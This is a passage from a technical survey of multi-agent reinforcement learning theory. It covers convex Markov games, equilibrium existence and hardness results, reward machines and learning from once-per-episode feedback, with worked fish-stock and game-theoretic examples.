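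An additive reward is linear in these frequencies:

$$(1-\gamma)\,V_i^\pi=\sum_{s,a}\lambda^\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

For permanent harvesting, the right-hand side is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac12$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the familiar value of 1.

The simplest non-additive case has one player, one state and two actions, A and B. If the player takes A with probability $p$, an additive reward is worth $p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B$. This is a straight line in $p$, so always taking A or always taking B is optimal. If the two rewards are equal, every $p$ is optimal. No additive reward makes an even mixture the only best policy, but the entropy of the action frequencies does:

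$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the player always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, $\log2\approx0.69$, at $p=\tfrac12$.

These frequencies are averages over many runs. A player who tosses one coin at the start and repeats the chosen action forever also takes each action half the time on average, even though each run contains only one action. Gemp and colleagues treat this player as choosing at random between two policies and average the two policies' utilities, which gives 0 instead of 0.69. Since utilities are concave, a player never gains by randomising between policies this way, so it is enough to look for equilibria in which each player has a single stationary policy, which may still randomise over actions in each state.

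Several common goals have concave utilities:

| Goal | Term in the utility |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Entropy, $-\sum\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$ |
| Imitation of an expert with frequencies $q_i$ | $-\sum\lambda_i\log(\lambda_i/q_i)$ |
| Equal time in states X and Y | $-(\lambda_i(X)-\lambda_i(Y))^2$ |
| Limiting a risky action to 10% of the time | $-100\max(0,\ \lambda_i(\text{risky})-0.1)$ |

Many learning algorithms give a bonus for the entropy of the policy, which measures only how random the player's choice is in each state. In the earlier corridor of 20 states, a player who tosses a fair coin in every state has the highest possible policy entropy but almost never reaches the far end. The entropy of the occupancy measure would be higher if the player moved on more often.

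With one player, the model becomes reinforcement learning with general utility, where the objective can be any function of the occupancy measure, as in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Why the usual existence proof fails

Value iteration needs a fixed reward for every action, which entropy doesn't provide. The slope of the entropy with respect to a frequency $\lambda$ is $-\log\lambda-1$, which is about 1.3 at $\lambda=0.1$ and $-0.9$ at $\lambda=0.9$. The benefit of taking an action once more therefore depends on how often the player takes it over the whole run, so an algorithm can't solve the last step first and work backwards.

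Fink's existence proof also fails, because a player's best responses need no longer form a convex set, as a small example shows. A ranger starts at a base, walks to a lake with probability $x$ and otherwise goes home. At the lake, the ranger takes a water sample with probability $y$ and then goes home for good. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the frequency of sampling is

$$\lambda=(1-\gamma)\,\gamma\,xy=\tfrac14xy.$$

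Suppose the ranger wants this frequency to be $\tfrac18$ and has the concave utility $-(\lambda-\tfrac18)^2$. Every policy with $xy=\tfrac12$ is optimal. One is to go half the time and always sample, and another is to always go but sample half the time. Averaging the two policies gives $x=y=\tfrac34$ and $xy=\tfrac9{16}$, so the ranger samples too often.

Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures does work. The ranger then reaches the lake $\tfrac34$ of the time and samples on $\tfrac23$ of those visits, so $xy=\tfrac12$. In general, best responses form a convex set of occupancy measures but not a convex set of policies.

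Describing all players by their occupancy measures doesn't rescue the proof, however. If the others' policies are fixed, player $i$ can achieve exactly the non-negative $\lambda_i$ that satisfy, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_{a_i}\lambda_i(s',a_i)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a_i}P^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i)\,\lambda_i(s,a_i),$$

where $P^{\pi_{-i}}$ averages the transitions over the others' actions. These constraints are linear, so each player faces a convex optimisation problem, which gives the games their name. But the constraints change whenever another player changes its policy. Gemp and colleagues plot an example in which the midpoint of two achievable pairs of occupancy measures is not achievable.

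The proof that an equilibrium exists uses a 1952 theorem of Debreu, which requires only that the sets of best responses be contractible. A set is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving the set. The ranger's best responses form a curve, which one can shrink along itself to one end. The theorem covers every game in which each player's utility is continuous and concave in that player's own occupancy measure.

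### Experiments with creative, human-like and fair play

To look for equilibria, Gemp and colleagues minimise an upper bound on exploitability, the most that any player can gain by deviating. They add $\tau$ times the entropy of its occupancy measure to each player's utility and compute the gradient with respect to that measure. They then keep only the part of the gradient that respects the constraints above. If this part has length $g_i$, player $i$ can gain at most

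$$\tau\log\big(|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal A_i|\big)+\sqrt2\,g_i.$$

With four states, two actions and $\tau=0.01$, the first term is about 0.02. The algorithm adjusts the policies to shrink the second term and gradually lowers $\tau$. It requires known transition probabilities. Because the bound is not convex in the policies, the algorithm has no convergence guarantee.

The entropy bonus can affect which equilibrium the players reach even after it has disappeared. Gemp and colleagues show this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma=0.99$, in which the state is the previous round's pair of actions. Two other methods, one that alternates gradient steps and one that traces a path of equilibria, ended in permanent defection, worth 0.33 per round. The new algorithm found a policy worth 0.47 per round that cooperates most of the time after mutual cooperation. The early bonus makes players visit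 every state, including mutual cooperation.

In a second version, the temporary bonus was for imitating people who had played the game in an experiment. The table gives the probability of cooperating in the next round:

| Previous round | After an entropy bonus | After an imitation bonus | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Only the other defected | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
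| Only this player defected | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Both defected | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| **Payoff per round** | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The policy learned with the imitation bonus is close to the human policy and earns slightly more. A player can gain at most 0.00014 from any state by deviating from the learned policy, compared with 0.47 by deviating from the human policy.

In a three-player public goods game, the entropy bonus led players to contribute 86% of the time after everyone had contributed, and 1% after nobody had. Each player made a profit of 0.03, compared with 0 under the other methods, where nobody contributed. The results were less exact in a larger task, where two agents had to pass through a doorway and reach their goals together. Each agent earned 24.5 but could have gained up to 1.7, about 7% of its utility, by deviating.

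Two experiments kept the non-additive term throughout. In one, two players choose every day between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 3 and the second gets 2. If both choose Stravinsky, the first gets 2 and the second gets 3. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Each player also loses the squared difference between the frequencies of joint Bach and joint Stravinsky days. In all ten runs, each player learned to choose its favourite 60% of the time. The two joint frequencies differed by at most 0.00002, and no player could gain more than 0.00003 by deviating.

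This outcome is fair, but the players meet on only 48% of days and earn 1.2 each per day, while taking turns would give them about 2.5 each. Choosing the favourite 60% of the time is also the mixed equilibrium of the one-day game without the penalty. The penalty does not remove unfair equilibria either. If both players always choose Bach, a player who stays away on a fraction $x$ of days loses at least $2x$ in rewards and reduces the penalty by only about $1-(1-x)^2=2x-x^2$, so neither gains by deviating.

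The other experiment used the safety penalty from the table of utilities. Two warehouse robots collected packages from the same place, where moving fast is dangerous if both are present. When both were there, they moved fast 69% of the time without the penalty and 42% of the time with it. The 42% can still be compatible with the 10% limit, because the limit applies to all time steps, including those the robots spend elsewhere.

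### Gradient domination without additive rewards

In *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis give a second existence proof, which also shows how players can learn. They prove that gradient domination still holds, meaning that if no small change to a player's policy helps to first order, the policy is a best response.

The proof has two steps. The first replaces the utility with an ordinary reward. Let $F_i$ be player $i$'s utility as a function of its occupancy measure, and let $\bar r_i(s,a_i)$ be the slope of $F_i$ with respect to each frequency under the current policy. A concave function lies below its tangent, so for any other occupancy measure $\lambda_i'$,

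$$F_i(\lambda_i')-F_i(\lambda_i)\ \le\ \sum_{s,a_i}\bar r_i(s,a_i)\,\big(\lambda_i'(s,a_i)-\lambda_i(s,a_i)\big).$$

The right-hand side is what player $i$ would gain in an ordinary Markov decision process with the fixed reward $\bar r_i$, up to the usual scaling. In the one-state entropy example with $p=0.1$, the slopes are 1.30 for A and $-0.89$ for B. With these slopes as fixed rewards, switching entirely to A would gain 1.98, but the player's largest actual gain is 0.37, from moving to $p=\tfrac12$. At $p=\tfrac12$ the two slopes are equal, so the bound is zero and no improvement is possible.

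The second step applies the known result for additive rewards to this decision process. By the chain rule, the gradient of the true utility with respect to the policy equals the gradient of the value with $\bar r_i$ held fixed. Combining the steps gives

$$u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\ \le\ C\,\max_{\tilde\pi_i}\big\langle\nabla_{\pi_i}u_i(\pi),\ \tilde\pi_i-\pi_i\big\rangle,$$

where $C$ is a distribution mismatch coefficient like the one for potential games.

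For $C$ to be finite, play must visit every state under every policy. The ranger example shows why. At $x=y=0$, the ranger never goes to the lake and would not sample there. Changing only $x$ or only $y$ leaves $xy$ at zero, so both slopes are zero even though the policy is not optimal. If the ranger sometimes starts at the lake, sampling there more often raises the utility even when $x=0$, so the slopes are no longer both zero.

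The existence of a Nash equilibrium now follows from Brouwer's theorem. The proof uses a map in which every player takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest valid policy. If the gradients are continuous, this map has a fixed point, where no player can improve to first order. By gradient domination, each player's policy there is a best response, so the fixed points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

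The ranger example is a counterexample to Barakat and colleagues' further claim that a perfect equilibrium always exists. A ranger who starts at the lake samples with frequency $\tfrac12y$ and therefore wants $y=\tfrac14$. One who starts at the base wants $xy=\tfrac12$, which is impossible if $y=\tfrac14$, so no stationary policy is optimal from both places. Their argument fails because it uses the same $\bar r_i$ for different starting distributions, although these slopes depend on the occupancy measure and therefore on where play starts. The proof for a single starting distribution is unaffected.

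### Joint concavity and what it excludes

Barakat and colleagues allow a player's utility to depend on the occupancy measures of all players. For example, the utility may measure how closely a team of robots' average visit frequencies match a target, such as equal time in every room. When one player changes its policy, the others' occupancy measures may change too, because all players share the same state. The tangent argument therefore requires $F_i$ to be jointly concave in all the occupancy measures.

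This excludes the product $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, where each factor is one player's frequency of some event. The product is 0 when both frequencies are 0 and 1 when both are 1. When both are $\tfrac12$, the product is $\tfrac14$, which is less than $\tfrac12$, the average of 0 and 1.

Sums of such products can create false equilibria. Suppose player 1 alone decides which of two places both players go to next, and $f$ is the share of time they spend in the first. If the utility is the product of the players' frequencies, summed over the two places, it equals $f^2+(1-f)^2$. At $f=\tfrac12$ the slope is zero and the utility is at its minimum, $\tfrac12$. Staying almost entirely in either place would bring it close to 1, so a player who follows the utility's gradient may stop at the worst policy.

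### Learning when there is a potential

If the game also has a potential that is a function of the players' occupancy measures, independent gradient steps increase it, as in ordinary potential games. Games with a team goal, such as exploring a building together, have a potential because the shared utility is one. When goals partly conflict, a potential usually exists only under strong restrictions on the transitions.

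Barakat and colleagues bound how much work the players need before their average gain from deviating falls to $\varepsilon$:

| What the players can observe | Order of the bound | At $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations | $10^4$ |
| Samples from any state and joint action | $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples | $10^8$ |
| Only runs from the starting distribution | $1/\varepsilon^5$ samples | $10^{10}$ |

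In the last case, the players must explore by taking random actions a small fraction of the time, on the order of $\varepsilon$. This makes their gradient estimates noisier, so each estimate needs about $1/\varepsilon^3$ runs instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. All three bounds grow with the sum of the players' action counts, so they avoid the curse of multiagents.

To estimate $\bar r_i$, a player first estimates how often it visits each state and action. If its utility depends on the other players' frequencies, the players also have to send each other their estimates in every iteration. The players must know the utility functions.

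The bounds assume that the slopes of $F_i$ are finite and change smoothly. Entropy violates this because its slope, $-\log\lambda-1$, becomes infinite as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and the imitation term has the same problem. One remedy is to add a small constant inside the logarithm. Debreu's theorem covers both utilities as they are, since it requires only continuity.

### Zero-sum convex games

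In a two-player zero-sum convex game, one player maximises and the other minimises a utility $U$ that is concave in the maximiser's occupancy measure and convex in the minimiser's. Shapley's iteration does not apply because there are no state values to back up. Plain gradient steps also fail, since they cycle even in matching pennies, a zero-sum convex game with one state.

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gave the first methods with a convergence guarantee. The methods use hidden concavity. A utility is hidden concave if it becomes concave after an invertible change of variables, where small changes in the new variables correspond to small changes in the old ones. Here the change is from policies to occupancy measures. The ranger's utility, for instance, is concave in the frequencies but not in $x$ and $y$.

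The change of variables is well behaved only if play starts in every state with positive probability. A change of size $\delta$ in the occupancy measure then changes the policy by at most $2\delta/\big((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)\big)$, which is $400\delta$ with 20 equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$.

With hidden concavity, a player who follows the gradient of its utility can't get stuck at a bad policy while the opponent's policy is fixed. To stop the cycling, Kalogiannis and colleagues subtract $\tfrac\nu2\|\lambda_2\|^2$ from the maximiser's utility, the same kind of penalty as in the learning algorithm for adversarial team games. The maximiser then has exactly one best response, which changes gradually as the minimiser's policy changes.

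In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and $-1$, let the minimiser show heads with probability $x$. Without the penalty, the maximiser is indifferent at $x=0.5$ and always shows heads for any larger $x$. With the penalty, the maximiser's best probability of heads is $\tfrac12+(2x-1)/\nu$, capped at 0 and 1. For $\nu=0.1$, this rises from 0.5 at $x=0.5$ to 0.7 at $x=0.51$ and 1 at $x=0.525$. The most that the maximiser can get against $x$ is therefore a smooth function of $x$, which the minimiser can reduce by small steps.

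The penalty also strengthens gradient domination by making the squared gradient norm at least proportional to the remaining gain, so the maximiser approaches its best response exponentially fast. Since the penalty is at most $\nu/2$, choosing $\nu$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$ keeps the error it introduces small.

The nested version of the method takes many maximiser steps for each minimiser step and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{5.5}$ iterations. The alternating version takes one step for each player, with very different step sizes, and needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, these factors are about 300,000 and one million. Both bounds are also polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\min_s\mu(s)$. If both players' utilities are already strongly concave in their own occupancy measures, the number of iterations grows only with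 $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Kalogiannis and colleagues tested both versions from 100 random starting points on repeated rock-paper-scissors with a fourth, useless action. Exploitability fell to a small positive level set by the penalty. A larger penalty sped up learning but left a larger error. Giving the maximiser more steps per turn made progress steadier.

### Hardness in general-sum convex games

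Every ordinary Markov game is a convex Markov game, because linear functions are concave. All the hardness results for Nash equilibria and stationary CCEs therefore also apply to general-sum convex Markov games, including Farina and colleagues' result for games with a single controller.

Non-additive utilities also make new problems hard. Anagnostides and colleagues' efficient algorithm for normal-form correlated equilibria works backwards through the stage games, which is impossible when utilities can't be written as a sum of per-step rewards.

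A theorem about concave games, a broader class, implies that the difficulty is more than a lack of suitable algorithms. In a concave game, each player picks a point from a convex set, and its utility is concave in that point. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) considers two players with quadratic utilities who each pick a point in $[0,1]^d$. It proves that for every constant $C$ there is a constant $c > 0$ such that finding a correlated equilibrium with at most $d^C$ strategy pairs, to accuracy $d^{-c}$, is PPAD-hard.

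The theorem applies directly to convex Markov games, although it isn't stated for them. In a game with $d$ states and two actions per player, where the next state is always uniformly random, a stationary policy is a point in $[0,1]^d$ that gives the probability of the first action in each state. Actions don't affect how often states are visited, so the occupancy measure is linear in the policy. Any concave game on $[0,1]^d$ is therefore a convex Markov game, and a correlated equilibrium recommends a whole stationary policy to each player.

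This game is hard because its non-additive utilities link the states. With additive rewards, each state would be a separate one-shot game with two players and two actions, and one could find even a Nash equilibrium by hand.

The hard games have a simple form. Given a continuous function $f$ from policies to policies, player 1 wants to copy player 2, while player 2 wants to play $f$ of player 1's policy:

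$$u_1(x,y)=-\|x-y\|^2,\qquad u_2(x,y)=-\|y-f(x)\|^2.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, $x=y=f(x)$, so finding one requires finding a fixed point of $f$, which is PPAD-hard in general. In a correlated equilibrium, player 1's recommendation $x$ must equal the average of $y$ given $x$, and player 2's recommendation $y$ must equal the average of $f(x)$ given $y$. Each policy recommended to player 1 is therefore an average of values of $f$ at such policies. Anagnostides and colleagues call a set of points with this property a fixed set.

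A fixed set need not contain a fixed point. If $f(x)=1-x$ on $[0,1]$, the points 0 and 1 form a fixed set because each is the image of the other, while the fixed point is $\tfrac12$. To find fixed points anyway, Anagnostides and colleagues slow the function down to $f_\alpha(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha f(x)$, which has the same fixed points. On a cycle of $k$ points, each step now has length at most $\alpha$, so the points are all close together. The steps also add up to zero around the cycle. If $f$ changes distances by at most a factor $L$, every point on the cycle satisfies

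$$\|f(x)-x\|\ \le\ (L+1)\,k\,\alpha.$$

With $k=100$, $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.0001$, the bound is 0.02, so each point is nearly fixed. One speed is not enough for fixed sets that are not cycles, so the full proof uses several copies of $f$ at different speeds and shows that at least one copy contains an approximate fixed point.

The theorem depends on its limit on the number of strategy pairs. If fixed sets may grow as the error shrinks, they are easy to find, because applying $f$ repeatedly gives an approximate one with about $1/\varepsilon$ points. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time and output are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. But learning is unlikely to provide one. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a player in a game tree may need exponentially many rounds before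 it could no longer have gained much by systematically replacing its strategies with others. This holds at inverse-polynomial accuracy, even with linear utilities and unlimited computing power.

Weaker equilibria remain tractable. Their difficulty depends on what a player may do with the policy recommended to it:

| Allowed deviations | Difficulty in concave games |
|---|---|
| One fixed policy, whatever the recommendation (CCE) | Ordinary no-regret learning works |
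| Linear functions of the recommendation | Polynomial time |
| Functions from a family with polynomially many parameters | Time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, or in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for quadratic utilities, with a fixed number of players |
| Any function (correlated equilibrium) | PPAD-hard under the limits above |

These positive results also hold for convex Markov games in which actions don't affect transitions. When actions do affect transitions, a player who changes policy also changes which occupancy measures the others can achieve. A player's utility then may not be concave in its policy, as in the ranger example, so the algorithms for concave games no longer apply directly.

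## Rewards that depend on the history of play

A utility of visit frequencies can express how often something should happen, but not in what order. Order often matters, for example when a miner has to fetch equipment before digging or a robot has to visit a charging station before entering a tunnel.

Suppose a player chooses A or B twice and gets a reward of 1 if the two actions differ. A player who picks the first action by coin toss and then switches always earns the reward, while one who picks it the same way and then repeats it never does. Both take each action half the time at each step, so any utility that depends only on visit frequencies gives them the same value.

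Conversely, rewards for individual runs can't replace a concave utility such as entropy, because a policy's value under such rewards is the average reward over its runs.

### Putting the history into the state

If the horizon is finite, any history-dependent reward becomes additive once the state includes the full record of play. The reward at each step then depends only on the enlarged state and the current actions, so backward induction works as usual.

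The cost is exponential in the number of steps. Two players with two actions each have four joint actions per step, so 20 steps allow

$$4^{20}=1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776$$

action sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Backward induction has to solve a stage game after each of the roughly 370 billion shorter sequences, and random transitions add more histories. Learning is also impractical, because a player almost never sees the same long history twice.

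### Reward machines

Most rewards depend on only a few facts about the past. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines to record just those facts. A reward machine is a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. At each step, a labelling function determines which relevant events, such as "found gold", occur. These events and the machine's current state determine the reward and the next machine state.

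*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then gold or platinum, then a market. Delivering gold gives a reward of 1, and delivering platinum gives 1.1. Digging without equipment earns nothing, and a trap ends the run. The reward machine needs five states: no equipment yet, equipment, gold, platinum and finished. The miner only has to know its position and the machine state, however long the run.

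If the player treats this pair as the state, the rewards are additive. Q-learning for reward machines, the algorithm from the 2018 paper, also reuses each observation. When the miner moves to a new square, the algorithm updates the value of that move for all five machine states, because the machine determines what the reward would have been in each. The algorithm converges to an optimal policy when there are finitely many states.

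That theorem applies to a single agent, as do two extensions. Corazza and colleagues learn an unknown machine from noisy rewards, assuming a known bound on the noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for a labelling function.

A reward machine is no more compact than a record of the full history if the reward depends on too much of the past. Suppose a player with two actions acts 20 times and earns a reward if its last ten actions repeat its first ten in order. After ten steps, the machine needs a separate state for each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible action sequences.

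### A bonus for never harvesting

Suppose the fish-stock game lasts two seasons without discounting, and each player who has never harvested gets a bonus of 1.5 at the end. The stock level alone no longer determines future payoffs, because it matters who emptied the stock. One extra bit per player, recording whether that player has harvested, is enough. This gives eight combinations, of which play from a Full stock can reach four:

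| Stock | Who has harvested | Bonuses if play ends here |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Neither | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Empty | Player 1 only | 0, 1.5 |
| Empty | Player 2 only | 1.5, 0 |
| Empty | Both | 0, 0 |

In the last season, the payoffs including the bonus are:

| Last season | Other restrains | Other harvests |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 3 |
| **Harvest** | 3, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

In the last season, restraining yields 0.5 more than harvesting whatever the other player does, so a Full stock is worth 3.5 to each player at the start of that season. In the first season, restraining yields $2+3.5=5.5$ against a player who restrains and 1.5 against one who harvests. Harvesting yields 3 and 1 in the same two cases. In the only equilibrium, both players restrain in both seasons and each gets 5.5. Without the bonus, both players harvest in the last season and the best equilibrium is worth 3.

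Any bonus above 1 has this effect, because harvesting in the last season gains exactly 1. The same argument works for any number of seasons.

Here the bits affect the values but not the choice of action, because a stock that is still Full has never been harvested. If an Empty stock grew back, the bits would affect the choice too. In the last season, a player who had already lost the bonus would harvest, while one who could still earn it would restrain. A policy that used only the stock level and the season couldn't do both. Over 20 seasons, the enlarged game has at most $8\times20=160$ combinations of state and season.

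### One automaton per player

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse this construction for any number of players. Each player has a goal written in temporal logic, such as "eventually reach the target and never collide", and its payoff is the probability that a run achieves the goal. A program translates each goal into an automaton. The state of the enlarged game, called the product game, is

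$$(s,\ m_1,\dots,m_n,\ t),$$

where $s$ is the original state, $m_i$ is the state of player $i$'s automaton and $t$ is the step number. After each joint action, the original game moves to its next state, and every automaton updates according to the events there. When play ends, player $i$ gets 1 if $m_i$ records success and 0 otherwise.

Each history of the original game corresponds to exactly one history of the product game, with the same probability and the same payoffs. A Markov policy in the product game is therefore a policy in the original game that remembers only the automaton states and the step number. Adalat and colleagues prove that corresponding policies have equal payoffs. Because each player's policies correspond separately, every unilateral deviation within this class gains the same amount in both games. Nash equilibria of the product game are thus equilibria of the original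 game when players are restricted to policies with this memory.

They also remain equilibria when players can deviate to policies that use more memory. As Song and colleagues note, a player always has a Markov best response to a Markov product policy, so remembering anything beyond the current product state doesn't help. The same holds for a CCE in which the players draw a fresh shared signal at every step.

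The argument requires every player to see every automaton's state. If the fish stock grew back and player 1 didn't know whether player 2 had harvested, player 1 couldn't tell whether player 2 was still trying to earn the bonus. Player 2's behaviour would then depend on information hidden from player 1. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Subramanian, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) studies general-sum games in which each player knows only its own reward machine. Its algorithms learn to predict the other players' actions and provably converge in finite games.

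### How the automata multiply

If each of $n$ players has an automaton with $k$ states, the product game can have $k^n$ times as many states as the original. With five-state automata, this factor is 25 for two players and 9,765,625 for ten. Since V-learning's bound is proportional to the number of states, separate automata can bring back an exponential dependence on the number of players.

One shared automaton avoids this if everyone's reward depends on the same facts, such as the total number of harvests. In a fully cooperative team, a single reward machine can describe the whole task. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) splits such a machine into sub-tasks for individual members. *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, constructs the team's machine automatically.

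Even one automaton can be very large. Building it from a temporal-logic formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, although Adalat and colleagues report that existing tools need only milliseconds for simple goals.

### Learning in the product game

The product game is an ordinary general-sum game, so learning a Nash equilibrium is as hard as before. *Reinforcement Learning With Reward Machines in Stochastic Games* (Hu, Gaglione and colleagues, 2023) uses Nash-Q for two players with one reward machine each. Its convergence theorem relies on the same restrictive assumption about stage games as the original Nash-Q.

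Adalat and colleagues need weaker assumptions when the horizon is finite. Their version of Nash-Q converges if, at the correct continuation values, a small change in a stage game causes only a small change in the payoffs of the selected equilibrium. They also assume that the algorithm keeps updating its value estimates for every reachable state and joint action, with suitable step sizes.

The two-season fish-stock game without a bonus violates this condition if the algorithm selects the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the first season, a player whose opponent shows restraint gets exactly 3 from either restraint or harvesting. If the learner slightly underestimates the value of the second season, mutual restraint stops being an equilibrium, and the payoff at the selected equilibrium drops from 3 to 1. With the bonus of 1.5, restraint is better by a clear margin, so mutual restraint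 remains an equilibrium despite small errors.

Adalat and colleagues ran experiments on eight games. Nash-Q finished only on a small matrix game repeated for 20 rounds, and the other runs timed out after 96 hours. Neural-network methods ran on all eight games, but they have no general convergence guarantee. To test the resulting policies, Adalat and colleagues trained one player at a time to exploit the others. This search can miss profitable deviations, and its results are noisy. With 32 test episodes and two players, the 95% error margin is about 0.52, about ten times their target tolerance of 0.05.

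A player's success rate in equilibrium may also be lower than required. In one pursuit game, the guard was supposed to catch the intruder at least 30% of the time, but against the best evasion it can do so only about 13% of the time. It therefore succeeds at most 18% of the time in any 0.05-Nash equilibrium, and more training can't raise that limit.

Discounting can change the goal as well. If episodes end on success, a discount factor of 0.99 makes a 50% chance of success at step 10 worth 0.45 and a 60% chance at step 100 worth 0.22, so the player prefers the less reliable plan. If all episodes have the same length, discounting scales every payoff equally and the equilibria stay the same.

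### One score per episode

A reward machine gives the learner a reward at every step, but sometimes the only feedback is a judgement of the whole episode. For example, a person can easily check whether a robot has folded the laundry, but not how much each movement contributed. The theorems below are for a single agent.

In the simplest case, the learner sees only an episode's total score, which is the sum of its per-step rewards. The objective is still additive, and only the feedback is less detailed. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, recover the rewards by least squares. If taking action A twice and action B once scores 5, and taking each once scores 3, then A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. With noise and many states, the learner needs more episodes, but each still gives one linear equation.

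*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends this to large state spaces. Its bound depends on coverability, which is small if one fixed distribution over states and actions at each step covers the visits of every policy reasonably well. For finite games, coverability is at most the number of state-action pairs. The classes of reward and value functions must contain the true functions, and completeness must hold for every candidate reward. The algorithm fits rewards and values together, because a learner that fits the rewards first may keep collecting data that never correct its mistakes. The algorithm has no general guarantee of fast computation.

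Learning can be just as data-efficient when the only feedback is a person's comparisons between pairs of episodes. Chen and colleagues assume that the person prefers the first episode with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the episodes' total rewards. If $R_1$ is larger by 1, this probability is about 73%. Adding a constant to every total changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

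Seeing only totals can still greatly increase the number of episodes needed. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem with known transitions and a reward that depends on $d$ parameters through a nonlinear function. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough when the learner sees per-step rewards, but the number grows exponentially in $d$ when it sees only totals. This doesn't contradict their general bound, because coverability can also be exponentially large.

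### Scores that are not sums

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a score that isn't additive. Each episode $\tau$ either succeeds or fails, and the probability of success is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top\phi(\tau)}},$$

where the learner knows the features $\phi(\tau)$ but not the weights $w$. The best policy may depend on history even if the features are sums over steps. Suppose the last choice is between adding 1 to the running total $w^\top\phi$ for certain and gambling on adding 3 or losing 1 with equal probability:

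| Total before the last choice | Success if safe | Success if gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| −4 | 5% | 14% |

A player should play safe when ahead and gamble when behind. If the features add up over steps, the state needs to include only their running totals instead of the whole history. Approximate dynamic programming can then find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

To learn efficiently in this way, Chatterji and colleagues also need an exploration assumption: features from different steps must be orthogonal, and some policy must make noticeable progress in every direction of the feature space. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, allow scores with more than two levels but assume that the transitions are known. The table compares how total regret grows over $N$ episodes:

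| Source | Score | Extra assumptions | Regret | Polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Success or failure | None | $\sqrt N$ | Not guaranteed |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Success or failure | Additive features, exploration | $N^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Elahi and colleagues | Several levels | Known transitions, varied data | $\sqrt N$ | Not guaranteed |

If we ignore constants, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes at the $\sqrt N$ rate and a million at the $N^{2/3}$ rate. The constants can grow exponentially with the size of the weights, because large weights can make success or failure almost certain, and observing the outcome then gives little information about the weights.

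### From one learner to several

These theorems do not automatically apply to games, even if only one player learns and the others keep their policies fixed. The results for hidden sums assume that the expected score of an episode is a sum of terms that each depend on one state and the learner's action there. Suppose the other player in the fish-stock game restrains half the time. If the learner restrains, its reward is 2 when the stock stays Full, because the other player must have restrained too, and 0 when the stock becomes Empty, for an average of 1. The expected score therefore also depends on the next state. The learner can correct for this by estimating a separate reward for each next state, or by using the other player's actions if it can see them.

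A central learner that sees all the actions could estimate every player's hidden rewards from the same kind of linear equations. But without further structure, each player has one unknown reward for every state and joint action, which brings back the curse of multiagents.

Foster and colleagues' general bounds for a central learner also cover episode scores, because their model needs only one reward per player in each round. A useful guarantee would still require a bound on the decision-estimation coefficient for the particular class of games and scores.

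## Players who avoid risk or reason imperfectly

One can change the players' objectives instead of restricting the game. Experiments in economics suggest that people dislike uncertainty about what others will do and that they make mistakes. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) proved that if both tendencies are strong enough, two players can find an equilibrium by no-regret learning for any payoffs.

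### Risk aversion and quantal response

Suppose the fish stock is Full and both players expect a Full stock to be worth 4 next season. Mutual restraint is then worth $2+0.5\cdot4=4$, so the stage game is:

| This season | Other restrains | Other harvests |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Harvest** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

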